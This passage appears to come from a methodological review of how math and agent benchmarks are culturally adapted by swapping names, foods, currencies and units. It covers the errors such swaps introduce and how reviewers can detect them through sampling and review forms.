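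Templates in several languages raise a further problem because their blanks have to correspond. In *MGSM-Pro*, a language model copies the blanks from the English template into an existing translation and matches names by position, so that James corresponds to Jacques. If the translator mentioned the two people in the opposite order, this method mismatches them, and in a problem about a loan it would exchange the debtor and the creditor. In *Sci-Rho* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of science problems with images, translators may move a blank within its sentence if the grammar requires it, but they may not change anything inside the braces. This is safer because the label still shows what belongs in the blank.

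### Compiling lists for the target culture

Karim and colleagues compiled a list of substitutes by hand for each entity type and country, using web searches, Wikipedia, national websites and blogs. The length of each list depends on how often the entity type occurs. Names have the longest list, while Pakistan's currency list contains only the Pakistani rupee.

Web searches tend to find people who are already well known. The Pakistani list of names includes the famous Pashto singers Zarsanga and Gul Panra. A model may associate such a name with much more than a nationality, which makes it a poor replacement for Lisa. Many entries are also full names, so the Pakistani chocolate problem repeats a child's first name and surname at every mention. A school register or a table of common first names would be a better source.

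The larger weakness is that the compiler of a list can't foresee the sentences its entries will go into. One GSM8K problem is about a man who lives near a beach, loves going there every day and counts the people he sees. In the Somali version, he lives near a "Tuulo" (village) and counts 50 people "at the Tuulo" on the first day. The arithmetic is unaffected, but the sentence no longer makes much sense.

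Lists also have to be organized by country, because countries that share a language can differ culturally. For the same reason, a Bengali bias test for India doesn't suit Bangladesh. Suchdev and Lovato found that language models used Bangladeshi taka for Bengali-speaking pupils in India, even though the prompt named India.

### Mapping repeated mentions and filling the blanks

The chocolate problem has two children, but its template has four blanks marked {Person name} and doesn't show which blanks refer to the same child. Karim and colleagues therefore kept a map for every problem of each blank's position and original entity. Lisa is at positions 0 and 10, and Peter is at 2 and 21, counting words and punctuation marks from zero. A short program picks one substitute for Lisa and uses it in both places.

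A wrong map can change the answer. In the chores problem, Amalia works for 4 hours, Megan for 2 hours longer than Amalia, and Dior for 4 hours longer than Amalia, for a total of 18 hours. If Megan's substitute fills the blank for Amalia in the last comparison, Dior's chore takes 10 hours instead of 8 and the total becomes 20.

Filling the blanks is the most mechanical step, but it can still damage the text. The program split each problem into words and punctuation marks and rejoined them with spaces, so the Moldovan history test has "80 %" and "multiple - choice questions". The added spaces can do more damage to numbers. A party problem that asks for .75 gift bags per guest has ". 75 gift bags" in the Surinamese version.

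Another problem gives the cost of filling a pool as "$.1 per cubic foot", which became "HTG .1" in the Haitian version. GPT-4o treated this as 1 gourde and gave an answer ten times too high. Karim and colleagues attribute the mistake to Haitians rarely using decimals with gourdes. They may be right, but ".1" after a space is also easier to misread than "$.1", and this example can't separate the two explanations. Writing such decimals with a leading zero, as in "0.1", before filling the templates would have avoided this ambiguity.

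### Letting a model choose the substitutes

Tomar and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Flash turn the GSM8K test problems into templates. Instead of using lists, they had GPT-4o-mini choose the substitutes for India, China, Japan, Korea and Africa. A program then put them into the templates.

The advantage is that GPT-4o-mini received the template along with the entities, so it could in principle pick a food that comes in boxes. Tomar and colleagues also instructed it to change only entities that didn't apply in the target culture, so it selected which ones to replace. The disadvantage is that a team has less control, because it can correct a list before using it but must read the finished problems to see what a model chose.

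Three annotators read the problems. According to the paper, only problems that passed this check went into the dataset, yet every regional version contains all 1,319. Either nothing failed or somebody repaired the failures, and the paper gives no count of repairs. The African version covers Kenya, Tanzania, Morocco and Nigeria together. These countries have four different currencies and, for the most part, different names and foods, so the version doesn't represent any one of them.

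### Swapping only names, organizations and currencies

Azime and colleagues swapped fewer types of entity and added automatic checks. Unlike the other two teams, they also had to produce text in the target language, so their procedure keeps an English version alongside the translated one. The table shows the loan problem at each step.

| Stage | What happens | Result for the loan problem |
|---|---|---|
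| 1 | The team takes the English problem | Mandy owes Benedict $100 |
| 2 | The team adds a plain translation | Mandy anadaiwa $100 na Benedict |
| 3 | A language model lists the entities in the English text | Names: Mandy, Benedict; currency: $; organizations: none |
| 4 | A program looks up substitutes that volunteers collected | Mandy → Camari; Benedict → Julani; "$" and "dollar" → shilingi |
| 5 | The program puts them into the English text | Camari owes Julani shilingi 100 |
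| 6 | A language model makes the same changes in the translation | Camari anadaiwa shilingi 100 na Julani |
| 7 | Automatic checks compare the result with the translation | The swapped version if it passes, or the text from stage 2 if it fails |

The model searches for entities in the English text because Azime and colleagues found this more reliable than searching in the other languages. They also tried conventional name-recognition software, but language models handled unusual spellings and capitalization better.

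Stage 6 needs a language model because find-and-replace would produce bad grammar in many languages. The prompt gives a French example, again with Janet's ducks. "Les canards de Janet" becomes "Les canards d'Andrea", because "de" shortens to "d'" before a name that starts with a vowel. The prompt also forbids retranslating the sentence, which keeps the rest of the wording the same in both versions.

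Stage 7 applies simple checks. The swapped text must be as long as the translation, presumably in words, since "shilingi" has more letters than "$". It must contain all the substitutes and none of the original entities, and it must score above 0.8 on a standard measure of text similarity. The team also allowed only one currency per problem, to avoid conversion errors. These rules can catch an added sentence or an original name left in the text, such as Benedict, but they can't detect a substitute that makes no sense.

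When a problem fails, the dataset keeps the plain translation, with Mandy and the dollars still in it. Azime and colleagues argue that this adds no noise, which is true of the answer key, but it weakens comparisons because some problems are identical in the two versions. About 86% of the test problems contain a suitable entity, so roughly 35 of the 250 in each language have nothing to swap, and the failed problems add to that number. If a model lost 5 points on the swapped problems, the loss on the full set would be at most 4.3 points. Teams using this design should record which problems actually changed so they can score them separately.

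Limiting the swap to three types avoids mistakes like the beach that became a village, but the procedure still made errors with organizations. Some organization names, such as "Dr. Wertz's School", contain a person's name, and the procedure sometimes confused the two types. It also sometimes replaced a school with another kind of organization. Azime and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on names and currencies. They also say the dataset is better suited to adding training examples than to tasks where every swap must preserve the exact meaning.

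### Money and units

Anyone who swaps a currency also has to decide whether to convert the amount. Karim et al., Tomar et al. and Azime et al. all kept the original number, as did *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a Bangla math benchmark in which $100 becomes 100 taka. This keeps the answer key correct, but it leaves Camari paying monthly interest on an unrealistically small loan.

Converting the amount makes the loan realistic. At 150 yen to the dollar, Mandy would borrow 15,000 yen and repay 15,900. But one cent is 1.5 yen at this rate, so any price with an odd number of cents ends in half a yen, and there is no half-yen coin. An item that costs $2.75, for example, would cost 412.5 yen. The table shows how a problem about several such items changes depending on how the half yen is handled.

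| Rule | Price of one item | Price of four | Items that $11, or its equivalent, will buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dollars | $2.75 | $11 | 4 |
| Keep the number | 2.75 yen | 11 yen | 4 |
| Convert at 150 and round up | 413 yen | 1,652 yen | 3 |
| Convert at 150 and round down | 412 yen | 1,648 yen | 4, with 2 yen left over |
| Convert at 200 | 550 yen | 2,200 yen | 4 |

Multiplying the old answer by 150 gives 1,650 yen, which is wrong with either rounding method. The last column is more troubling because a count shouldn't depend on the currency. At 413 yen per item, a customer with 1,650 yen is 2 yen short of buying a fourth.

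One solution is to recalculate every answer from the rounded prices. Another is to choose an exchange rate of 100 or 200 yen to the dollar, so that every cent is a whole number of yen and all the sums scale exactly. Neither is the market rate, but prices in a word problem only have to be plausible. With either solution, the team must know which answers are amounts of money and which are counts or percentages, since only the amounts should change.

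Conversion also makes scores harder to compare. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed with GSM-Symbolic that models' results on GSM8K problems vary when only the names and numbers change. If the swap turns 100 into 15,000, a lower score may come from the larger number. It is therefore better to keep the original numbers when testing whether unfamiliar entities confuse a model, and to convert them in material for pupils or in a simulation of a real shop.

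Units of measurement need the same decision. None of the 54 entity types that Karim and colleagues used is a unit, so the Haitian pool is still measured in feet. Tomar and colleagues told their model to change units but leave the values alone. This keeps the answer correct as long as a problem has only one unit. The pool is 6 feet by 4 feet and 5 feet deep. If the feet became metres and the price applied to a cubic metre, it would still cost 12 to fill, but a depth of 5 metres would be implausible for a pool that size.

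Swapping units changes the answer to a problem that uses two related units. Three feet of ribbon makes 6 pieces of 6 inches each, but three metres makes 50 pieces of 6 centimetres each. Applying the made-up-word test to the units catches such problems in advance.

### Swapping entities in an agent benchmark

A word problem contains all its facts in a few sentences. But in a benchmark for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, the same entity may appear in a database, a program and a set of instructions, and every copy has to change. In tau-bench, a widely used benchmark of this kind, the model under test acts as a customer-service agent that looks up and changes records by calling software tools, while a second model plays the customer. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapts three tau-bench settings to Japan: an airline, an online shop and a phone company.

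Yano and colleagues translated the text with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a fixed glossary, then gave the customers invented Japanese names, addresses and phone numbers. They converted prices at 150 yen to the dollar, rounded to whole yen, and changed the time zone from US Eastern to Japanese time. They also replaced twenty American airports with Japanese ones, for example New York's JFK with Tokyo's Haneda. They made each of these changes in the conversation, the database, the values that the tools accept and the code behind the tools.

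Rounding does little harm in this design because the agent calculates with the rounded prices in the database. In one task, a customer exchanges a 22,984 yen desk lamp for one that costs 20,286 yen and gets 2,698 yen back. Some amounts are less convincing. In another task, the agent refunds 989,100 yen, or about $6,600, when a customer moves from business class to economy on a booking that now includes only Japanese airports.

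Of the 278 tasks, 27 needed further changes because the swap had affected them, and 24 of these had the same problem with names. In the English version, the simulated customer can work out its name from a user ID or an email address. The Japanese IDs are in Latin letters, as in "minoru_okada_3817", but a name like Minoru can be written with many different Japanese characters. The team added a sentence to these tasks giving the simulated customer its name.

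The other three changes were harder to foresee:

- One customer lived in Princeton and found the airports in Newark and Philadelphia equally convenient. These had become Narita and Nagasaki, about 1,000 kilometres apart, with no suitable home between them. The team removed the reference to where the customer lives.
- Another customer wanted to fly to the West Coast. San Francisco and Los Angeles had become two airports near Osaka, while Seattle had become Sendai, so the West Coast no longer matched any one region. The customer now wants to go to Tohoku, the region around Sendai.
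- A third customer was a French speaker with imperfect English. In the Japanese version the customer's first language is Chinese, because its writing system is closer to Japanese.

All three involve a relation between entities, such as the distance between two airports. A table that replaces one airport at a time can't preserve such relations. The team found the problems by reading every task.

To find out what happens without this work, Yano and colleagues made a second Japanese version with an existing machine-translation procedure that leaves American entities in place. They ran two agents on both versions and had a language model assign a cause to each failure. In the online shop, this model attributed failure to the benchmark itself in 54 of one agent's 342 attempts on the machine-translated version, compared with 4 on J-tau. For the other agent, the figures were 56 and 6.

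Most of these failures came from the tools, which had Japanese descriptions but code that still required English. When a customer cancelled an order because it was no longer needed, the agent passed on the reason in Japanese and the tool rejected it. Names also caused some trouble. A customer called Daiki Johnson, from Denver, gave his name in Japanese script, and the agent couldn't find him until it tried Latin letters. The two versions also had different amounts of human review, so the comparison supports careful localization in general more than entity swapping in particular.

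Yano and colleagues also tested whether the airline and shop tasks could be solved. They ran a strong model on each task three times and examined those it failed at least twice. They found 18 tasks that were already faulty in the English original, including one with the wrong price for a garden hose and one that counted cancelled flights in a customer's travel costs. A swapped dataset inherits errors like these from its source, and the same trial run would take very little compute for a set of word problems.

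## Why swapped items stop making sense, and how to catch them

The customer from Princeton needed rewriting because the task depended on the distance between two airports. Word problems also depend on relations between the things they mention, since their characters must be able to own, cook, count or sell those things in the place and season described. Suchdev and Lovato call such problems "short narrative worlds" whose entities interact. A blank marked {food items} records only that a food goes there. The sentence may also need a food that comes in pieces, fits in a box and can be carried from door to door, and a program that picks from a list of foods doesn't check for this.

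The risk grows with the number of swaps. If each substitute has a 95% chance of fitting its sentence, a problem with five substitutes has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of making sense. Real problems probably do better, because most of their entities are people's names, which fit almost anywhere. Errors are concentrated in the rarer types, especially foods, animals and family members.

### Sixty-four sai bhaji

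In the original chocolate problem, Lisa sells three and a half boxes of chocolate bars and Peter sells four and a half. They sell 64 bars in total, and the pupil has to work out how many are in a box. Together they sell eight boxes, so the answer is 64 ÷ 8 = 8. In the Pakistani version by Karim and colleagues, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell the same numbers of boxes of sai bhaji, and the pupil has to work out how many sai bhaji are in a box, which is still 8.

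Sai bhaji is a curry that people eat with rice or bread. It doesn't come in pieces, so "64 sai bhaji" is as odd as "64 porridges", and it doesn't normally come in boxes or half boxes. It is also an everyday household dish, so a neighbour who wanted some would probably make it. Selling door to door is a familiar way for American children to raise money, and replacing the food with any other would not have changed that part of the story.

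With some effort, a reader can make sense of the problem by imagining tubs of curry packed eight to a carton. A model doesn't need to, since it only has to divide 64 by 8. Marking answers against the key therefore won't reveal the fault, and neither will checking whether the substitute is Pakistani, because it is.

The dictionary already contained better substitutes. Its Pakistani list of pastries and desserts includes barfi, ladoo and gulab jamun, which come in pieces that shops pack in boxes. But the template labelled the chocolate bars {food items}, so the program drew from another list. The list of sweets could also have produced a swap that made no sense, because it includes halwa, which can be a soft pudding.

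Azime and colleagues left foods and animals out of their swaps because of faults like this, although their software could easily have replaced them. They give no count to support the decision, but examples from other datasets suggest they were right.

### Ways in which a substitute can fail

A swap can also fail when the new food isn't counted or packaged like the original. In one problem, two people compete to eat the most fruit roll-ups, an American sweet that unrolls into a flat sheet. Beatrice's portion is two roll-ups wide and 24 long, and Marcell's is three wide and 14 long, so they eat 48 and 42. In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) had small language models adapt problems like this for India. One model changed the roll-ups to laddoos, which are balls, but kept the dimensions, making one portion "two laddoos wide and 24 laddoos long".

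Another model substituted jalebis (fried spirals) and turned the sheet into stacks. It also changed "two roll-ups wide" to "twice as wide". If this means twice the other contestant's three stacks, the first contestant eats 6 × 24 = 144 and the average rises from 45 to 93. This attempt to make the scene more natural broke the answer key, while the laddoo version keeps its answer even though it makes no sense.

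Swapping names can change a problem's answer when a pronoun identifies a person. Suppose Lisa and Peter both have marbles and "she gives him four". If a program replaces both names with women's names, the reader can't tell who gave marbles to whom. In the sai bhaji problem, Peter became Yusra, a woman's name, but this did no harm because the only personal pronoun is "they". In the Solomon Islands data, "Mary decides to give his tambu man" a holiday, where the mismatched pronoun reads badly but doesn't affect the answer.

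Family relations do affect the answer. In the original holiday problem, Tom gives his wife an anniversary getaway, with plane tickets at $5,000 each and a hotel at $1,800 a day for three days. Readers assume that Tom goes too, so the answer includes two tickets and comes to $10,000 + $5,400 = $15,400. The Solomon Islands version replaces the wife with a *tambu man*, or father-in-law, and the anniversary with Christmas. In the Pakistani version, Khalid gives his *jija*, or brother-in-law, a getaway for Eid.

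In the Solomon Islands version, GPT-4o counted one ticket and got 10,400. Karim and colleagues interpret this as a failure to handle non-Western family structures. The later statement that "they" are there for three days gives this interpretation some support. But readers could tell from "wife" and "anniversary" that the giver was travelling too, and the swap removed both words. People do buy relatives a holiday without going along, so a model or a pupil could reasonably count one ticket.

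Geography and climate limit what can happen in a place. If Mogadishu replaces Boston in a problem about a boy who earns money by shovelling snow, the arithmetic still works, but the job doesn't exist there. Swapping animals can cause a similar problem. One GSM8K problem asks how many legs the pets in a shop have, given 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds. The Somali version replaces them with elephants (*maroodi*), leopards (*shabeel*) and large birds of prey (*gorgor*). The answer is still 48, because the new animals have as many legs as the old ones, but pet shops don't sell elephants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook the *gorgor* for giraffes and counted 68 legs. Somalia has dogs and cats, so the problem didn't need new animals.

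Each country's institutions have their own forms and terms. When Jin and colleagues adapted an item about new employees and tax forms for Korea, they replaced the American W-4 with a Korean withholding-tax certificate, so the form still matched the country. The names of school years are often overlooked. Suchdev and Lovato found that models always kept terms like "third-graders", although the equivalent is *terza elementare* in Italy, Class 3 in Pakistan and Standard 3 in India.

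Religious rules can forbid an ordinary activity. Suppose that in a template, someone hosts a {holiday} lunch for 12 guests. Thanksgiving and Christmas work, but Ramadan doesn't, because observant Muslims fast from dawn to sunset and would host the meal in the evening. The conflict can also come from words that nobody swapped, like the interest on Camari's loan.

A swap can change an event but keep the old event's practices, as when language models produced egg hunts at Eid. Sahoo and colleagues describe a milder case, an adaptation in which Billy selling DVDs on a Tuesday becomes Rohan selling CDs on Diwali. They object that selling CDs has no meaningful connection with the festival. By comparison, they note that people in Bengal associate Durga Puja with going from one *pandal*, or festival pavilion, to the next.

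Another model left "Tuesday" unchanged, and they marked this as a failure to adapt the event, which seems too strict. Tuesday is also an ordinary day in India, and a man selling DVDs on a Tuesday is at least as believable as a man selling CDs on Diwali.

### How often swapped items are incoherent

Few studies have measured whether swapped items still make sense. Suchdev and Lovato labelled 6,489 changes, but they recorded only what happened to each entity. They didn't judge whether a substitute was appropriate or whether the whole problem still made sense, partly because neither annotator knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian. Karim and colleagues checked 130 problems to see whether GPT-4o had found the right entities. The sai bhaji problem would pass that check, since "chocolate bars" is correctly marked as a food.

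The ratings in the Indian study are closer to what a team needs. Sahoo and colleagues had five people from different parts of India rate 50 adapted GSM8K problems from each of seven models for cultural relevance, from 0 to 5. Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 2.68 across the models. These scores are poor, but they don't translate into a fault rate, because a problem can also score low if the model changed too little. The largest model had only 9 billion parameters, so current models may well do better.

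The closest thing to a failure rate comes from a dataset that was translated without any swaps. In *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2024) translated Winogrande into eight African languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Shona. Each Winogrande item is a short text in which the reader must work out which of two people or things fits a blank. Two evaluators per item judged whether a typical native speaker could find the translation "strange, incoherent, or disrespectful". Of the translated items, 74.2% passed and 20.6% failed even though the translation was understandable.

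That second figure is probably higher than the true rate of incoherence. An item passed only if both evaluators called it typical, so a single "maybe" failed it. Some Winogrande items are also strange in English. In one, Jessica thinks "Sandstorm" is the greatest song ever written, Patricia hates it, and the reader has to decide which of them bought a ticket to a jazz concert. Swapping the entities could lower the failure rate by removing unfamiliar things, or raise it by putting familiar things where they don't belong.

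Poor translation can also hide the effect of a swap. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (2024) tested questions that a language model had adapted from English into Indonesian and Sundanese. Reviewers marked a question wrong for any error, however small, and most of the errors came from translation. The total number of faulty questions would therefore be a poor measure of how well the entities were chosen.

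Even careful work leaves some faults. After a professional translation and the survey on stereotypes, Jin and colleagues still discarded 3.9% of the remaining templates, about 11 of them, because too few Koreans could answer a question about the text correctly. Some of the texts were too ambiguous. This figure covers newly written templates as well as adapted ones, so a team that wants to know the fault rate of its own swaps has to measure it.

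### Who should review the items

Jin and colleagues had 100 Koreans answer each survey question. Three male computer science graduate students, all of Indian origin, checked every version Tomar and colleagues produced, including the African, Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones. The students had to confirm that the numbers and structure were intact, the substitutes suited the culture, and the meaning hadn't changed by accident.

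Any careful reader can check the numbers, and the students could judge the Indian names and foods from experience. But nothing in the paper indicates that they knew the other cultures well enough to notice an unnatural Korean or Moroccan problem. They also had to read 6,595 problems, five versions of each of 1,319. Their approval is therefore reasonable evidence about the arithmetic in all five versions, but weak evidence of cultural fit outside India.

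A reviewer in Karachi should see at once what is wrong with "64 sai bhaji", but a reviewer in London might well accept it. On its own, *bhaji* can mean a vegetable fritter, which is how most British diners know it, and fritters can be counted and put in boxes.

Two or three people are enough to check a word problem, for example to say whether a curry comes in boxes. The Korean team needed many respondents because it had to find out what a whole society believes about particular groups. The reviewers of word problems should live in the target society and come from different parts of it, because local people disagree too. In the Indian study, the average rating for one model ranged from 1.26 to 2.48 depending on the rater. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.21 and 0.59.

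Repeated ratings can show how much of this disagreement is noise. In *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual test of whether models understand what speakers imply, one annotator rescored a sample of 52 candidate translations after two weeks, and a second annotator scored the same sample. If a reviewer often disagrees with their own earlier judgements, the instructions probably need work.

The reviewers also have to read the finished text. Azime and colleagues inspected their whole test set, 4,500 problems in 18 languages, but they describe human verification as comparing the entities with the replacement dictionary. That comparison can confirm that Camari replaced Mandy, but not that the resulting sentence makes sense.

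Language models are cheaper reviewers than people, but the evidence for them so far is discouraging. Sahoo and colleagues had two models score the same kind of adaptations. People gave the worst model an average of 0.75 for cultural relevance, while the two judge models gave it 2.71 and 3.21. Both judges were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so this result may not hold for current models. A team can test a current model by giving it some items that local reviewers have already rejected.

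Another quick way to find faulty items is to check the ones a strong model gets wrong. In the data from Karim and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 28 problems in their original form but failed the Pakistani versions. One person could read those 28 in an hour. They may include problems like the one about plane tickets, but probably not the sai bhaji problem, which is easy to solve.

### How many items to read

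Finding no faults in a sample doesn't show that the full set has none. If a fraction p of the items is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n items contains no faults is about (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault rate of 2% and a sample of 150, this is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5%. A sample of 150 with no faults therefore makes a rate much above 2% unlikely, but doesn't rule out lower rates. In a set of 1,198 problems, about two dozen could still be faulty.

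When reviewers find no faults, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same upper limit on the fault rate at 95% confidence. The limit is 5% for a sample of 60 and 1% for a sample of 300. It rises quickly if reviewers do find faults. In a sample of 150, the limit is about 3% with one fault and about 5% with three.

This arithmetic assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only half, the fault rate could be as high as 4% even when a sample of 150 looks clean. A team can estimate how much its reviewers miss by mixing some known bad items, such as the sai bhaji problem, among the items they review. If the reviewers catch eight out of ten, the upper limit on the fault rate should be 2% ÷ 0.8, or 2.5%. Ten planted items give only a rough estimate, but they would expose a reviewer who approves everything.

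Faults cluster in a few entity types, so random sampling is a poor way to find them, though it estimates the fault rate well. Of the 1,198 GSM8K problems with cultural entities, about 134 mention a food, 59 a family member and 28 an animal. A random sample of 150 would contain only about 17, 7 and 4 of these. It is better to read every problem in these three groups, at most 221 in total, and then draw a random sample from the rest. Each country's version needs its own review, because the same template can work with one country's foods and fail with another's.

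### A short review form

Alhanai and colleagues asked about strangeness, incoherence and disrespect in a single question, so a "yes" doesn't show what needs fixing. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark built around individual countries, separates some of these judgements. Its reviewers judge whether a native speaker could plausibly have written each query, and whether each scenario is realistic and free of factual errors about things like places, products and prices. A review form for swapped items also needs to cover the answer key and stereotypes.

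| Question | How to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer still hold? | Solve the item before looking at the key | The holiday for a father-in-law, which may need one plane ticket or two |
| Could this happen here? | Picture the scene, including the place, season and occasion | Eight sai bhaji in a box; elephants in a pet shop |
| Would a local person put it this way? | Read the item aloud, and record translation errors separately | "Third-graders" in a Pakistani school |
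| Does it rest on a stereotype? | Ask whether the substitute is ordinary there or only what outsiders expect | A village replacing the beach in Somalia, which has a long coastline |

Reviewers should answer the last three questions before they see the original, because a reader who knows that the problem was about chocolate can easily overlook the curry. They should also be able to answer "unsure", and a second local reviewer should check any item marked that way. To catch stereotypes, someone should also read the list of substitutes for the whole dataset, because one Somali problem that takes place in a village is unremarkable, but a dataset in which nobody lives in a city can suggest a stereotype.

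The simplest repair is often to undo the swap. Dogs, beaches and Tuesdays can stay in a Somali or Indian problem. If the original entity is foreign, a reviewer can suggest a replacement that fits the sentence, such as barfi for the chocolate bars. The door-to-door sale would still need changing, perhaps to a stall at a school fair.

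## What happens when a language model chooses the substitutes

A language model can rewrite a whole problem instead of filling blanks in a template that someone has to write first. It could change the door-to-door sale as well as the chocolate bars. Teachers can use models this way too. Suchdev and Lovato cite a survey in which 37% of teachers in OECD countries used generative AI for some of their work in 2024.

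However, some faults are visible only across the whole dataset. If half the boys are called Aarav, each problem still looks fine when read on its own.

### How the audit worked

Suchdev and Lovato had three models from mid-2025 (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) adapt 60 GSM8K problems. The versions for Italian pupils were in Italian and Sicilian, those for Pakistani pupils in Sindhi and Urdu, and those for Indian pupils in Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi. Each model adapted every problem into all seven languages, which makes 1,260 adapted problems. Suchdev and Lovato told the model that it was an elementary school math teacher in the country concerned and asked for a translation that fits the pupils' culture, but they didn't specify which entities to change.

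The researchers then matched each of the 309 entities in the English problems with its counterpart in every adapted version. GPT-4.1 generated the initial matches, and a person corrected them. That gave 6,489 pairs, each with one of five labels.

| Label | What happened to the entity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | It stayed the same | The tooth fairy is still a tooth fairy in Sicilian |
| Localized | A local value of the same type replaced it | Sharon became Carmela |
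| Generalized | A vaguer term replaced it | "Cheddar" would become "cheese" |
| Type changed | Something of another type replaced it | The sign "$" became the word "euro" |
| Missing | Nothing in the translation corresponds to it | A brand name would disappear |

A second annotator labelled 966 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 91% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.86). Agreement was highest for Bengali, which neither annotator knows. The labels are evidently clear enough to apply using an English back-translation, but the annotators could agree on a label and still both miss a wrong Bengali word.

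### How far the models agreed

All three models made the same type of change in 62.5% of cases, but they chose the same value in only 33.5%. To replace the name Sarah in an Italian version, one model might pick Giulia, another Sofia and another Chiara. The 33.5% includes entities that all three kept, so they agreed on a new substitute even less often.

Claude localized the most, GPT-4.1 preserved the most, and Gemini was the most likely to change an entity's type. These tendencies held across all seven languages, so switching models midway through a dataset will probably change the style of adaptation.

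The disagreement over particular values is harder to interpret because Suchdev and Lovato took only one answer per problem from each model, at a setting that allows some randomness. Claude might have replaced Sarah with a different name on a second run. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model and how much from chance.

They also point out that disagreement can be healthy variety, since many substitutions have no single right answer (Giulia and Chiara work equally well in a problem about apples). But they are concerned that the models disagree with one another while each draws on its own narrow range of substitutes.

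### How much variety was lost

To measure that range, Suchdev and Lovato used Shannon entropy, which falls when a few values account for most of the mentions. If pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to name i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If eight problems need one name each and all the names are different, each name has a share of 1/8 and the entropy H is 3 bits. The entropy is 2 bits if four names are used twice each, and 0 bits if one name is used eight times. The effective number of names is 2^H, which is 8, 4 and 1 in these cases.

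A simpler measure is the number of different entities, which *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses to compare the cultural range of texts in 13 languages. But a count can hide heavy repetition. If 100 problems use ten names, one of them 91 times and the others once each, the count is ten but the entropy is only 0.72 bits, less than the 1 bit that two equally common names would give.

Entropy fell in all 21 combinations of language and model. The average drop ranged from 0.06 bits for Gemini in Sicilian to 0.30 bits for Gemini in Hindi. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in every combination except Gemini in Italian and Gemini in Sicilian.

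These averages look small because they cover 26 broad categories, many of which hardly changed. Personal names lost 2.64 bits, which cuts the effective number of names by a factor of 2^2.64, or about six. The English problems have 56 entries for people. If each had a different name, a sixfold cut would leave about as much variety as nine equally common names. Names alone account for roughly half of the overall average loss.

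The likely reason is that a model adapting one problem has no record of the names it used in the others. It picks a probable name each time, and the same few names are always the most probable. Combining several models' outputs would help, but not enough. Even if three models used completely different names, mixing their problems equally could add at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to their average entropy.

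The evidence for names is convincing, because different names rarely become the same name in translation. The losses in other categories are less certain, because Suchdev and Lovato compared values after Google Translate had translated them back into English. Life events such as weddings lost 0.59 bits on average, but the models preserved 93% of them, and changes to the other 7% could explain only a small part of that loss. The loss probably arose mostly because the other languages use one word for some events that English distinguishes. Hindi, for example, uses *shaadi* for both "wedding" and "marriage".

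Some of the lost variety reflects correct adaptation. Currency terms lost about 0.9 bits in Urdu and Sindhi, where dollars, dollar signs and coins can all become rupees. This loss doesn't need fixing, because Pakistani shops use only one currency.

### What the models changed and what they kept

Suchdev and Lovato gave each entity type a balance score, the share of entities the models localized minus the share they preserved. A score of 1 means the models always localized that type, and −1 means they always preserved it.

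| Entity type | Localized | Preserved | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency names | 94% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Personal names | 96% | 4% | 0.92 |
| Foods | 87% | 8% | 0.79 |
| Currency signs | 29% | under 1% | 0.29 |
| Baked goods | 19% | 6% | 0.13 |
| Units of measurement | 38% | 45% | −0.06 |
| Occupations | 30% | 52% | −0.23 |
| Life events | 4% | 93% | −0.90 |
| Roles such as "student" | 1% | 99% | −0.98 |

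The models mostly changed surface features of culture. They localized names, money and food almost every time, but kept life events and American grade levels. Keeping an entity is often right, since people get married and go to university in all seven settings, though it makes less sense for grade levels.

A score near zero can have two causes. The models were divided on units of measurement, which matters because changing a unit can also change the answer. With currency signs, they almost never kept "$" and usually wrote out the local currency's name instead, which counts as a change of type and so doesn't affect the score.

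A story gives a model much more room for deeper changes than a math problem, where the numbers have to stay the same, yet the results look similar. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) asked five models for stories on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. They distinguish templated localization, which puts local names and objects into a generic story, from holistic localization, in which the plot and values differ too.

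They trained a classifier to guess the intended nationality from the text. On stories by GPT-4o Mini it was almost always right, with an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. They then deleted the words most closely associated with each nationality, and once the top 11% were gone, the classifier did no better than chance. For stories by the other models, this took deleting between 9% and 17%. The opening "there lived a young boy named", followed by a local name, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities.

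This shows that a small part of the vocabulary carries the national differences, but the rest of the wording varies too. After the deletions, two GPT-4o Mini stories on the same topic for different nationalities still shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences. The plots vary much less. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) summarizes a study by Rettberg and Wigers, who used GPT-4o Mini to generate 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all followed one outline, in which the main character reconnects with a small community and settles a minor conflict peacefully. A team that wants more than new names therefore has to ask for specific changes, since leaving the model free to make them isn't enough.

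### Repetition, stereotype and wrong region

Discussions of model-written adaptations often run three faults together, although each needs its own check.

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Half the boys in a Hindi dataset are called Aarav | Count every substitute across the dataset |
| Stereotype | Every family in South India wakes up to filter coffee | Ask local readers whether the detail is ordinary or what outsiders expect |
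| Wrong region | A wedding in Kolkata has *rangoli*, where local people would call the floor art *alpana* | Ask a reader from that particular place |

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. A dataset could mention fifty different dishes that are all tourist clichés, or use the same ordinary name in every problem. Models writing in Urdu and Sindhi produced egg hunts at Eid, which is a different problem because the festival is right for Pakistan and only the activity is wrong.

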